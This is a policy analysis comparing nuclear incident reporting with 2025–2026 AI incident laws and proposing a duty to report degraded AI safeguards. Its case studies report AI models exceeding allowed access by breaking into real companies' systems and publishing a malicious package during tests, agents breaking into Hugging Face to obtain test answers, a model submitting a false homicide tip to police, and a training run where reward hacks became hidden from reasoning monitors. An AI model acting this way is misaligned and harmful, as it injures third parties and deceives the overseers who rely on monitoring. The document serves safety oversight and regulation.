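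The NRC's outside committee of reactor safety experts chose not to review the 2024 draft. It may have less opportunity to review later rules, because the agency scheduled a separate final rule rescinding functions of the committee for 30 September 2026.

The criterion for seriously degraded conditions seems likely to remain. On 30 March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, licensing rules that developers of new reactors can use instead of the older ones. Part 53 contains a similar criterion, so developers that use it will still have to report a badly weakened plant. This is useful because new designs may rely on different barriers and safety systems, and a general criterion can cover faults that a list based on today's reactors would miss.

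### Fewer calls and fewer inspections

In 2024, NRC staff concluded that the agency could do without six kinds of immediate notification, relying on licensee event reports (LERs) and normal inspections to provide the information instead. The commissioners have since approved a 38 per cent cut in resources for safety inspection, part of what Morgan Lewis's blog *Up & Atom* described as the most substantial revisions to the oversight process since it began.

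The cut would affect early warning more than long-term analysis. Licensees would still file LERs on three of the six kinds of event, including losses of safety functions. Precursor analysts could continue to estimate the risk of those events, and the functional failure indicator would still count them. But the written report might not reach the NRC for up to 60 days. Until then, the NRC would depend mainly on its inspectors to find out about an event, or on licensees choosing to tell the inspectors.

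For the other three kinds of event, there would be no LER either. Losing the calls about news releases would do little harm because the releases are public, though the NRC might have less time to prepare for questions. Licensees make only about three calls a year about contaminated patients across the fleet. Losses of emergency capability are a more serious concern. Licensees reported 50 or 60 of them a year after the 2014 guidance, and the NRC explained in 2021 why it might have to respond immediately.

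Suppose inspectors would normally find half of such losses within a week without a call from the licensee. If the 38 per cent cut reduced their chances in proportion, they would find 31 per cent. The effect could be much smaller, because resident inspectors would still work at the plants and licensees would probably keep telling them about major problems. The NRC could also direct its remaining inspection hours to the most important equipment. But in 2020 its staff refused to rely on voluntary conversations with inspectors, and the case for relying on them is weaker when inspectors have less time.

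The inspection cut also makes the commissioners' 2021 conditions harder to meet. Either inspectors follow up events that licensees no longer report by telephone, which is work the commissioners wanted licensees to keep doing, or the NRC knows less about what is happening at the plants. When the staff judged in 2024 that this loss of information was acceptable, they assumed the larger inspection programme, so the NRC needs to reassess that judgment before completing the rule.

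## What AI laws require when a safeguard fails without harm, 2025 to 2026

Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose safeguard fails without hurting anyone usually does not have to report the failure. AI developers in the United States had no general duty to report safety incidents until SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

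The state laws followed a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. They mainly required developers to publish their safety protocols, but also to report incidents.

### California's four triggers

SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

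- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
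- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

The first three triggers require actual harm. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to tell the state. The fourth trigger requires no injury, but it applies only if the model acted deceptively, and most safeguards can fail without that.

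Suppose a software update switches off a filter that blocks questions about making biological weapons. The developer notices after three weeks and finds no sign that anyone exploited the gap. SB 53 would not require a report, even if the filter had been off for a year, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived anyone.

The developer must file any required report within 15 days of discovering the incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and must alert an appropriate authority sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. The report goes to the California Office of Emergency Services. It must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The law does not require the developer to report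 the cause or corrective action, both of which an LER must include.

The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. State officials can share them with the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) reported that those copies may have trade secrets removed. Starting in 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on the incidents. Another developer that wanted to check its own systems for the same fault might wait a year for a summary, whereas Farley's staff could look up other plants' notifications by number.

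The office might also learn of a weak safeguard through one other SB 53 requirement. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley Austin. These summaries are also confidential. A summary could mention a failed control only if the developer's assessment covered the failure.

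### The wording that New York dropped

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It required a report within 72 hours of a "safety incident", which could be a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, among other events. An event counted even if it injured no one, as long as it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

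Under this wording, the developer with the broken filter would have had to consider whether to report the failure, which SB 53 does not require. It could have argued that three weeks without harm were not evidence of greater risk, or that one filter among several was not "critical". Nuclear licensees have had the same kinds of argument for decades over "seriously" and "significantly".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), provides for a new office to receive the reports. It also allows the original developer of a model that an unaffiliated company has modified to state the limits of what it knows about the incident. This concession is practical because a developer that has released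 its weights may have no way to investigate what others did with them.

Hochul signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final text placed the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and aligned several key definitions with California's. It also removed failed controls as a trigger for reporting. The required contents of a report, as IRMI lists them, are now the same four items as in California. New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours.

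By adopting California's list, New York's legislature gave up the only state provision that directly covered a broken safeguard. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* noted that the alignment could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states, which is a real benefit. AI agents also often do small things that no user asked for, and under the earlier wording a cautious developer might have reported hundreds of them, much as nuclear licensees reported trivial faults before 1984. But the legislature could have narrowed the trigger for autonomous behaviour and kept the one for failed controls.

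### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". An incident counts as serious only if it directly or indirectly led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list is broader than California's, but the harm must still have happened.

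The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it, including Anthropic and Google, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code sets a reporting deadline for each kind of incident and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. Signatories must make a first report of such a breach within five days, even if nobody is injured. In this respect the code goes further than either state law.

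The code also requires each signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been materially undermined, and the code mentions near misses as a possible reason. If the explanation relied on the filter against biological weapons questions, three weeks without it might require an update. This is the closest provision in force to a duty to report a degraded safeguard. However, it works more slowly than an incident report, and a developer could decide that no update was necessary if it considered its other safeguards sufficient.

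| Rules | What requires a report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Access to the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, police or another suitable authority | Exempt from records requests; yearly summary from 2027 |
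| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) | Closely follows California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The office will publish an annual report |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential |
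| EU code of practice | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | Same | Confidential |

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law might cover more than the state laws do. A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act defined "critical safety incident" without requiring death, injury or loss of property. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum compared the draft with the state laws and noted that it left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls. Depending on the rest of its wording, the draft could have covered the broken filter but not this kind of deception, which is the only harmless failure the state laws cover. It would have applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue.

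Part of this framework became the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte (2026) and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats.

By December 2026, Congress had a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer proposals before it, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

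The proposals differ mainly in how the government would learn about a model's risks. FRONTIER and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have independent organisations check models, and MONITOR would also require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Evaluators on site might hear about a broken filter in conversation, without a formal report, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. But in 2020, NRC staff refused to let such voluntary conversations replace a reporting duty.

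SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would give developers a reason to prevent such actions, but a victim could claim only after learning what happened. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

### Three disclosures in 2026

Anthropic and Google published accounts of three failures in 2026 that show how these laws work in practice. The table gives the main dates.

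| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems during tests | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in of the same kind | January 2026 | August | September |
| A Claude model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Within about two months | 9 October |
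| A penalty in a Google training run reaches the model's written reasoning | Before October 2026 | Before October 2026 | 13 October |

### Test environments connected to the internet

Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models run without the usual misuse filters, so safety depends on isolating the exercise from the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explained that a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Irregular, had left internet access open, even though the instructions told the models they had none.

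In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the third exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

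Anthropic started looking only after being prompted by OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found the three incidents the next day. The fault had gone undetected for about three months, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

The first search missed some runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

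SB 53 did not require a report of any of these incidents on the facts Anthropic published. The models did damage, including deleting records, but nobody was injured and the losses were far below $1 billion. The remaining trigger is deception, and in its September assessment Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight.

That finding was hard to reach. In July Anthropic wrote that the models believed they were in a simulation, and treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief, and it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it usually carried on, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Some tests weakly suggested that its statements did not match its internal state. A developer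 applying the deception trigger would have to settle such questions to know whether a report was due. Anthropic's assessment took longer than the 15 days the law allows after discovery, whereas it was clear within a day whether the isolation had failed.

The case for a mandatory report is strongest under the EU code, because it covers serious breaches that involve cyberattacks. If these incidents qualified, the five-day deadline, counted from 24 July, would have fallen on 29 July, the day before Anthropic published its account. The account mentions no report to a regulator, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic did not make one, because such reports are confidential. New York's original wording would also have been relevant, since the isolation was a technical control and clearly failed.

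A separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August shows why the state of the safeguard matters. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet in that case, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had connected it deliberately. Only Anthropic's tests involved a barrier that everyone wrongly believed was in place.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

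On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken other unintended actions on real websites. The models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* that some of the sites belonged to governments.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote in the tip form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

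The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Publication came 83 days after the tip. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

None of the laws appears to have required a report of the tip. It injured nobody, and SB 53 covers a model deceiving its developer, whereas this model deceived the police. The EU code might apply to the attacks on outside servers if any of them was a serious breach, but probably not to a form that ended up in a spam folder. The more important weakness was in the company's monitoring, because a model contacted a police force and nobody at the company noticed for weeks. Under a law based only on consequences, that weakness is trivial because the spam filter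 caught the form.

### Google's training run

The third failure happened entirely inside a company. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with automated monitors, to catch misbehaviour. One common kind is reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task properly. If training penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

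Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a model accidentally came to mention its hacking less often. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

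A monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned would have missed about one in nine hacks at the start and more than one in three at the end. Someone who watched only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

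No law required Google to report this. Nobody was hurt, and a small experimental run probably falls below the size at which SB 53 applies. Even if the same accident happened in a frontier model, the developer would have to decide whether silence in the reasoning counted as a deceptive technique and whether it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. If it affected a model on the market whose Model Report relied on monitoring its reasoning, the EU code might require the developer to update that report. Other companies using the same kind of monitor would learn of the problem only if the developer chose to publish it, as Google did.

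## Defining a reportable degraded safeguard for an AI system

A nuclear-style rule would require an AI developer to report a degraded safeguard even if no harm followed. A safeguard would count as degraded if it performed materially below what the developer claimed or relied on. The laws of California, New York and the EU contain no such general duty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of official arrangements for AI safety, examines whether incident reporting covers near misses, hazardous situations and precursors. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely.

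### Proposals for reports before harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, and distinguishes four stages. A hazard is a flaw in a system, and it becomes a situation when the system is exposed to the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event is one that caused harm. A faulty misuse filter on a public model is already a situation, even if nobody has asked the model a dangerous question. A rule that covered only near misses might therefore leave it out, just as it might leave out a failed pump that nobody had needed to use.

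In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2025) proposed a standard AI incident report covering the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. They also recommended an independent agency to investigate what such reports might not reveal. For a degraded safeguard, the entries on harm would often be empty. The regulator would learn more from the safeguard's claimed and measured performance, how long the fault lasted, and which other safeguards were working.

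*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) starts with the OpenAI failure that prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Nobody was injured, so under the definition shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws, only the deception trigger could have applied. Arnold and Llerena object that a regulator often needs the report to tell whether an incident meets that trigger. They would extend reporting to information that demonstrates a safety or security failure, including failures in models that the public cannot use.

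*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the proposal closest to a degraded-safeguard rule, and it draws directly on the NRC's criteria. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The paper's nuclear example is a Connecticut licensee that notified the NRC in 2024 because its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the core was about to melt.

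Ortega argues that this test is clearer than asking whether an event "could plausibly lead" to harm, because the developer does much of the thinking in advance. But "any event" sets no threshold of seriousness, which was also a weakness of the design-basis clause that the NRC deleted. Ortega's plan also covers only publicly released models, so it would miss many failures in testing and training.

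### A definition based on the nuclear rules

The nuclear terms have rough equivalents in AI:

| Nuclear plant | AI system |
|---|---|
| Safety barrier, such as the containment | Safeguard, such as a misuse filter, access control or an isolated test environment |
| Safety function, such as removing decay heat | Protective function, such as stopping people from getting help with biological weapons |
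| Train | One of several safeguards that can each perform the same protective function |
| Design basis | The threats the developer considered and the performance it claims against them |
| Allowed outage time | How long the system may run while a safeguard is below its claim |

A workable definition needs five rules. The numbers in them are illustrative, and a regulator would have to set its own.

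1. The developer lists each protective function and the safeguards that perform it, including which models, users and traffic each safeguard covers.
2. For each safeguard, the developer states the performance it claims, how it measures this, and how long the system may run below that level. For each function as a whole, it states the minimum protection it considers acceptable.
3. A safeguard is seriously degraded if it is not working where the list says it should be, or if it misses at least ten times as much as the developer claimed.
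4. A protective function could have failed if the safeguards still working would not have provided the minimum protection, whether or not anyone tried to cause harm.
5. The developer does not have to report misses that its claim already allows for, the failure of one component that others in the same safeguard immediately replace, or a planned change if it revised its claims beforehand.

The separate minimum in the second rule prevents trivial reports like those the NRC's design-basis clause produced. A filter that blocks slightly less than its developer claimed may still provide enough protection, like a pump that runs slightly below its design flow.

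The response depends on how much protection was left:

| What the developer finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| A protective function could have failed | Notify the regulator within 72 hours and submit a written report within 60 days |
| A safeguard was seriously degraded for longer than its time limit, but the others provided the minimum protection | Submit a written report within 60 days |
| A safeguard was seriously degraded for a shorter time, and the others provided the minimum protection | Record the fault in a private log that the regulator can inspect |
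| A safeguard fell below its claim but was not seriously degraded, and the function had at least the minimum protection | Record the fault in the same log |

The exclusions have to be narrow. Some US states once exempted companies from reporting data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the key. An exclusion for "expected" misses could become a similar loophole in an AI rule, so the developer should have to state the expected rate before the fault occurs.

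Planned changes need the same treatment. Anthropic retrained the biology filter on its Fable 5 model to block fewer harmless requests, and checked that the filter would still generally catch harmful ones. Such a change does not degrade the filter if the filter still meets its claim for harmful requests. If a change meant to let through more harmless requests also lets through many more harmful ones, the developer should have to report it like any other fault.

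### A filter that blocks 80 per cent instead of 99

In this invented example, a developer claims that its misuse filter blocks 99 per cent of one class of dangerous requests. The developer requires the whole protective function to block at least 95 per cent, and allows the filter to be seriously degraded for up to seven days. On 1 June, a faulty update reduces the filter's block rate to 80 per cent. Engineers repair it nine days later, on 10 June, and a search of the records finds no misuse.

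The filter now misses 20 per cent of these requests, 20 times the claimed rate of 1 per cent, so it is seriously degraded. If people sent 10,000 such requests during the nine days, about 2,000 would have got through instead of 100.

Suppose the developer has no other safeguard against these requests. The function provided 80 per cent protection, below the 95 per cent minimum, so it could have failed. The developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours and later submit a written report, even though the search found no misuse. Similarly, a nuclear licensee must report two failed feedwater pumps even if the normal supply never stopped.

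Now suppose a second, independent safeguard checks the model's answers and stops 90 per cent of whatever the filter misses. Then 2 per cent of the requests would have succeeded (20 per cent × 10 per cent), so the function still provided 98 per cent protection and no prompt notice is necessary. But the filter was degraded for nine days, longer than the seven-day limit, so the developer must still submit a written report. If the engineers had repaired the filter within four days, a log entry would have been enough.

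The second case depends on the two safeguards being independent. If the developer built both from the same examples of dangerous requests, they may miss the same kinds of request. The second safeguard might then stop only half of what the filter misses, and 10 per cent of all dangerous requests would succeed. Protection would be 90 per cent, below the minimum, and the developer would have to notify the regulator. To find out, the developer has to test the second safeguard on the requests that got past the filter.

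### Discovery, look-back and retraction

The 72 hours should start when anyone working for the developer has good reason to doubt that a safeguard meets its claim. Suppose an outside tester warns the developer about the filter at noon on 8 June. The notice would be due by noon on 11 June, and if the engineers were still unsure, the developer would report the doubt. Under the approach the NRC adopted for damaged barriers in 2024, the clock would generally start only when the engineers finished their evaluation. If that took until 24 June, the regulator might not hear about the filter until 27 June.

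Warnings from outside the developer must also start the reporting clock. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A developer that started the clock only when its own monitors raised an alarm could be late in many cases.

For faults that have ended, the nuclear limit of three years before discovery seems long enough, because developers replace models much faster than utilities replace reactors. Keeping records is harder, because logs of what users typed raise privacy concerns. The developer could keep its test results and a history of changes to each safeguard, which would show when a fault began without storing every conversation. If one fault affects several models, the developer should file one report and update it, so that the number of reports does not depend on how the developer counts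 faults.

The developer could retract a notice if later analysis showed that the safeguard had worked, for example if the test was faulty. A quick repair or a finding of no misuse would not justify a retraction. The original text should stay on the record next to the retraction, as it does for event notifications.

### Eleven months without a biological-weapons filter

A real case closely resembles the invented one but lasted much longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the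 logging of suspicious conversations.

Anthropic later had one of its models check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but thought it more likely that other faults of this kind existed.

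Under the definition, the filters were seriously degraded because they were not working on traffic they should have covered. The remaining safeguard was the screening of contractors by outside companies, many of which could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers, so the function could have failed. If Anthropic discovered the gap in April, when it closed the gap, a 72-hour notice would have reached a regulator about four months before Anthropic published its account on 14 August 2026.

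A developer could also have missed this fault by drawing up its list badly. Anthropic had not considered the human feedback platforms at all in its February risk report, and it later raised the risk stated there from "very low" to "low". The list should specify the traffic that each safeguard covers, because a filter can pass every test on the public service while switched off somewhere else.

### Three disclosures under the definition

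Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are the clearest example of a reportable case under this definition. Their isolation from the internet was not working and the usual misuse filters were off, so the function could have failed. Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, so it would have had to file a notice by 27 July at the latest, without first deciding whether the models had deceived anyone. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been reportable for the same reason.

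A test based on harm can reach the same result, but only after the harm has occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies AI events from news coverage. Its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classes these events as an incident because harm had occurred. Under a safeguard test, Anthropic would have had to report the open connection even if no model had used it.

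No deadline would have revealed the connection sooner. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. After Davis-Besse, the NRC dealt with the same problem by requiring inspections. The AI equivalent would be a required check, before each test, that the environment is isolated. Anthropic has since begun building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, initially for eight weeks and with access to staff and transcripts.

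The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. Anthropic had not told the model to avoid submitting forms, so the only safeguard to judge is Anthropic's monitoring. A delay of weeks would count as serious degradation if Anthropic had claimed that its monitoring would detect such behaviour within a day, but without a claim there would be no standard to measure the delay against. A regulator could ensure that there is one by requiring developers to state a detection time for any model with live access to the internet.

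The fault in Google's training run would not have been reportable. Such a small experiment would probably not have been on the list, and even in a production model, a threefold rise in unmentioned hacks would fall short of the tenfold threshold. The fault would go in the log unless it took the monitoring function as a whole below its minimum.

This result is a little uncomfortable because other developers could benefit from knowing about the fault. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Anthropic also found that several of its training runs had unintentionally exposed models' written reasoning to the process that scored them. Two developers had made similar mistakes, and a regulator that could read both companies' logs might recognise a common weakness and warn the others.

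### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

AI has no agreed design basis. The NRC reviews a nuclear plant's design before licensing it, whereas AI developers largely choose their own safety claims. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report may be the closest to a published design basis, since it describes threats, the measures against them and the overall risk. But developers can rewrite such documents, and by August Anthropic had changed one of its thresholds from AI that can "significantly help" people make novel weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A regulator should therefore judge a fault against the claims in force when it occurred.

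A reporting duty would also give developers a reason to claim less. Ortega acknowledges this, and suggests that a government body review the claims before release and insist on a few broad ones. The survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Wasil's more demanding idea that developers should have to show that their activities keep certain risks below set limits. That would provide a proper design basis, but it comes close to licensing, which is a much bigger step than reporting. More modestly, the law could name a few functions that every large developer must cover and require it to publish its minimum for each, so that a developer that claimed very little would at least have to do so openly.

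Measurements of safeguards are also less certain than measurements of pumps. Suppose a developer tests its 99 per cent filter every week with 500 dangerous requests. It should expect about five to get through, but ten or more will get through by chance about 3 per cent of the time, so a threshold of ten would cause a false alarm once or twice a year. At the tenfold threshold, 50 would have to get through, which would almost never happen by chance. A high threshold therefore prevents most false alarms caused by random error, but it misses smaller declines.

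A developer's own tests may overstate how well its filter works if the test requests are easier to block than a skilled attacker's. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's report that the UK AI Security Institute was much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new ways past the company's safeguards. The best remedy is to count outside testers' results when judging whether a safeguard performs as claimed, although these testers may also miss a method that an attacker later finds.

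The single-failure criterion also doesn't transfer well to AI, because one weakness can defeat several AI safeguards at once. A plant can protect two pumps from the same fire by placing them far apart, but two software safeguards may share code, training data or a setting, as Anthropic's filters and logging did. The regulator could presume that safeguards depend on each other until the developer shows otherwise. This would lead to some unnecessary notices but give developers a reason to test their safeguards together.

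A pump that fails to start one time in four is broken, but some bypasses of a misuse filter are expected, because every filter lets something through and people constantly look for new ways around it. Wei and Heim add that a company can often patch a security flaw, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. If developers had to report every successful bypass, the regulator would receive too many minor reports, as the NRC did before 1984. The developer should log individual bypasses and report a method only if it works so widely that it takes the safeguard past the threshold. For instance, the developer would log a trick that works on one oddly worded request but report a method that works on most requests in a dangerous class.

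The last difference is that publishing a report about a broken filter can help someone exploit it. The cyber security rule for nuclear plants handles this with confidential reports and private logs, and an AI rule could use both and add a public summary. The regulator would receive the technical details in confidence. After the repair, the public would learn which function was affected, for how long, and whether the developer found any misuse, but not how anyone got past the safeguard. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could also combine and anonymise reports.

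Secrecy also has drawbacks. The NRC withheld many documents that turned out to contain nothing sensitive, and plants' private cyber logs are useful only if inspectors read them. Confidentiality should therefore expire once the weakness no longer exists, unless the developer can explain why the details would still help an attacker. When Anthropic had one of its own models review its August report, the review criticized the company for completely removing an informative incident that it could have described in more general terms. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

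### Objections to a reporting duty

The nuclear record suggests that reporting rules create costs even when no report is filed, because licensees spend time evaluating events that they end up not reporting. Supporters of reporting sometimes underestimate these costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, argues that companies bear a cost only when an adverse event occurs, and that regulators can ask for less documentation about less severe events. AI developers change their software far more often than utilities change their pumps, so they might have many more cases where it is unclear whether to report. Numerical thresholds would make most of these quick to decide, but developers would still have to pay for the tests needed to apply the thresholds.

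A duty to report can also discourage companies from keeping the records it depends on. Wei and Heim note that fear of liability is a common reason for not reporting, and that companies worried about lawsuits may deliberately document less. In a survey they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to do fewer risk assessments if it has to report only what those assessments reveal and nothing requires them to be thorough.

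The best approach is to require a minimum programme of testing and to penalise developers for missing tests or concealing results, but not for the faults they report. Limited protection from lawsuits would also help, though it should not cover any negligence behind those faults. Even then, using the same reports for both learning and punishment is difficult. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems do both, because the two aims usually require opposite designs. The NRC's functional failure indicator has this problem.

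Another possibility is to leave reports of harmless failures voluntary, as most near-miss systems do. *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* describes a proposal that would require reports of deaths and other severe events but keep near-miss reports voluntary. Supporters of voluntary reporting usually cite US aviation, where staff report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA has received more than two million of these reports since 1975. But when the railways copied this system, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join willingly, because the developers compete closely and already share little about their models.

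Voluntary reports could still supplement a narrow duty, especially for faults like Google's that fall below the threshold but might interest other developers. Some companies are already setting up internal reporting. In September 2026, when it disclosed six more incidents, OpenAI introduced a process for its staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Such a process could supply entries for the private log with little extra work.

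Nobody has shown that the benefits of a duty to report degraded AI safeguards would exceed its costs. Wei and Heim did not fully compare the two, and they accept that other measures might achieve the same goals better. The closest evidence they cite is that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 per cent on average. Those breaches had already happened, so the finding is limited evidence for the value of reporting a weakness that nobody has exploited. A legislature could start with the prompt notice for lost protective functions, which should be rare, and add the written reports for single safeguards only if the first few years of notices proved useful.
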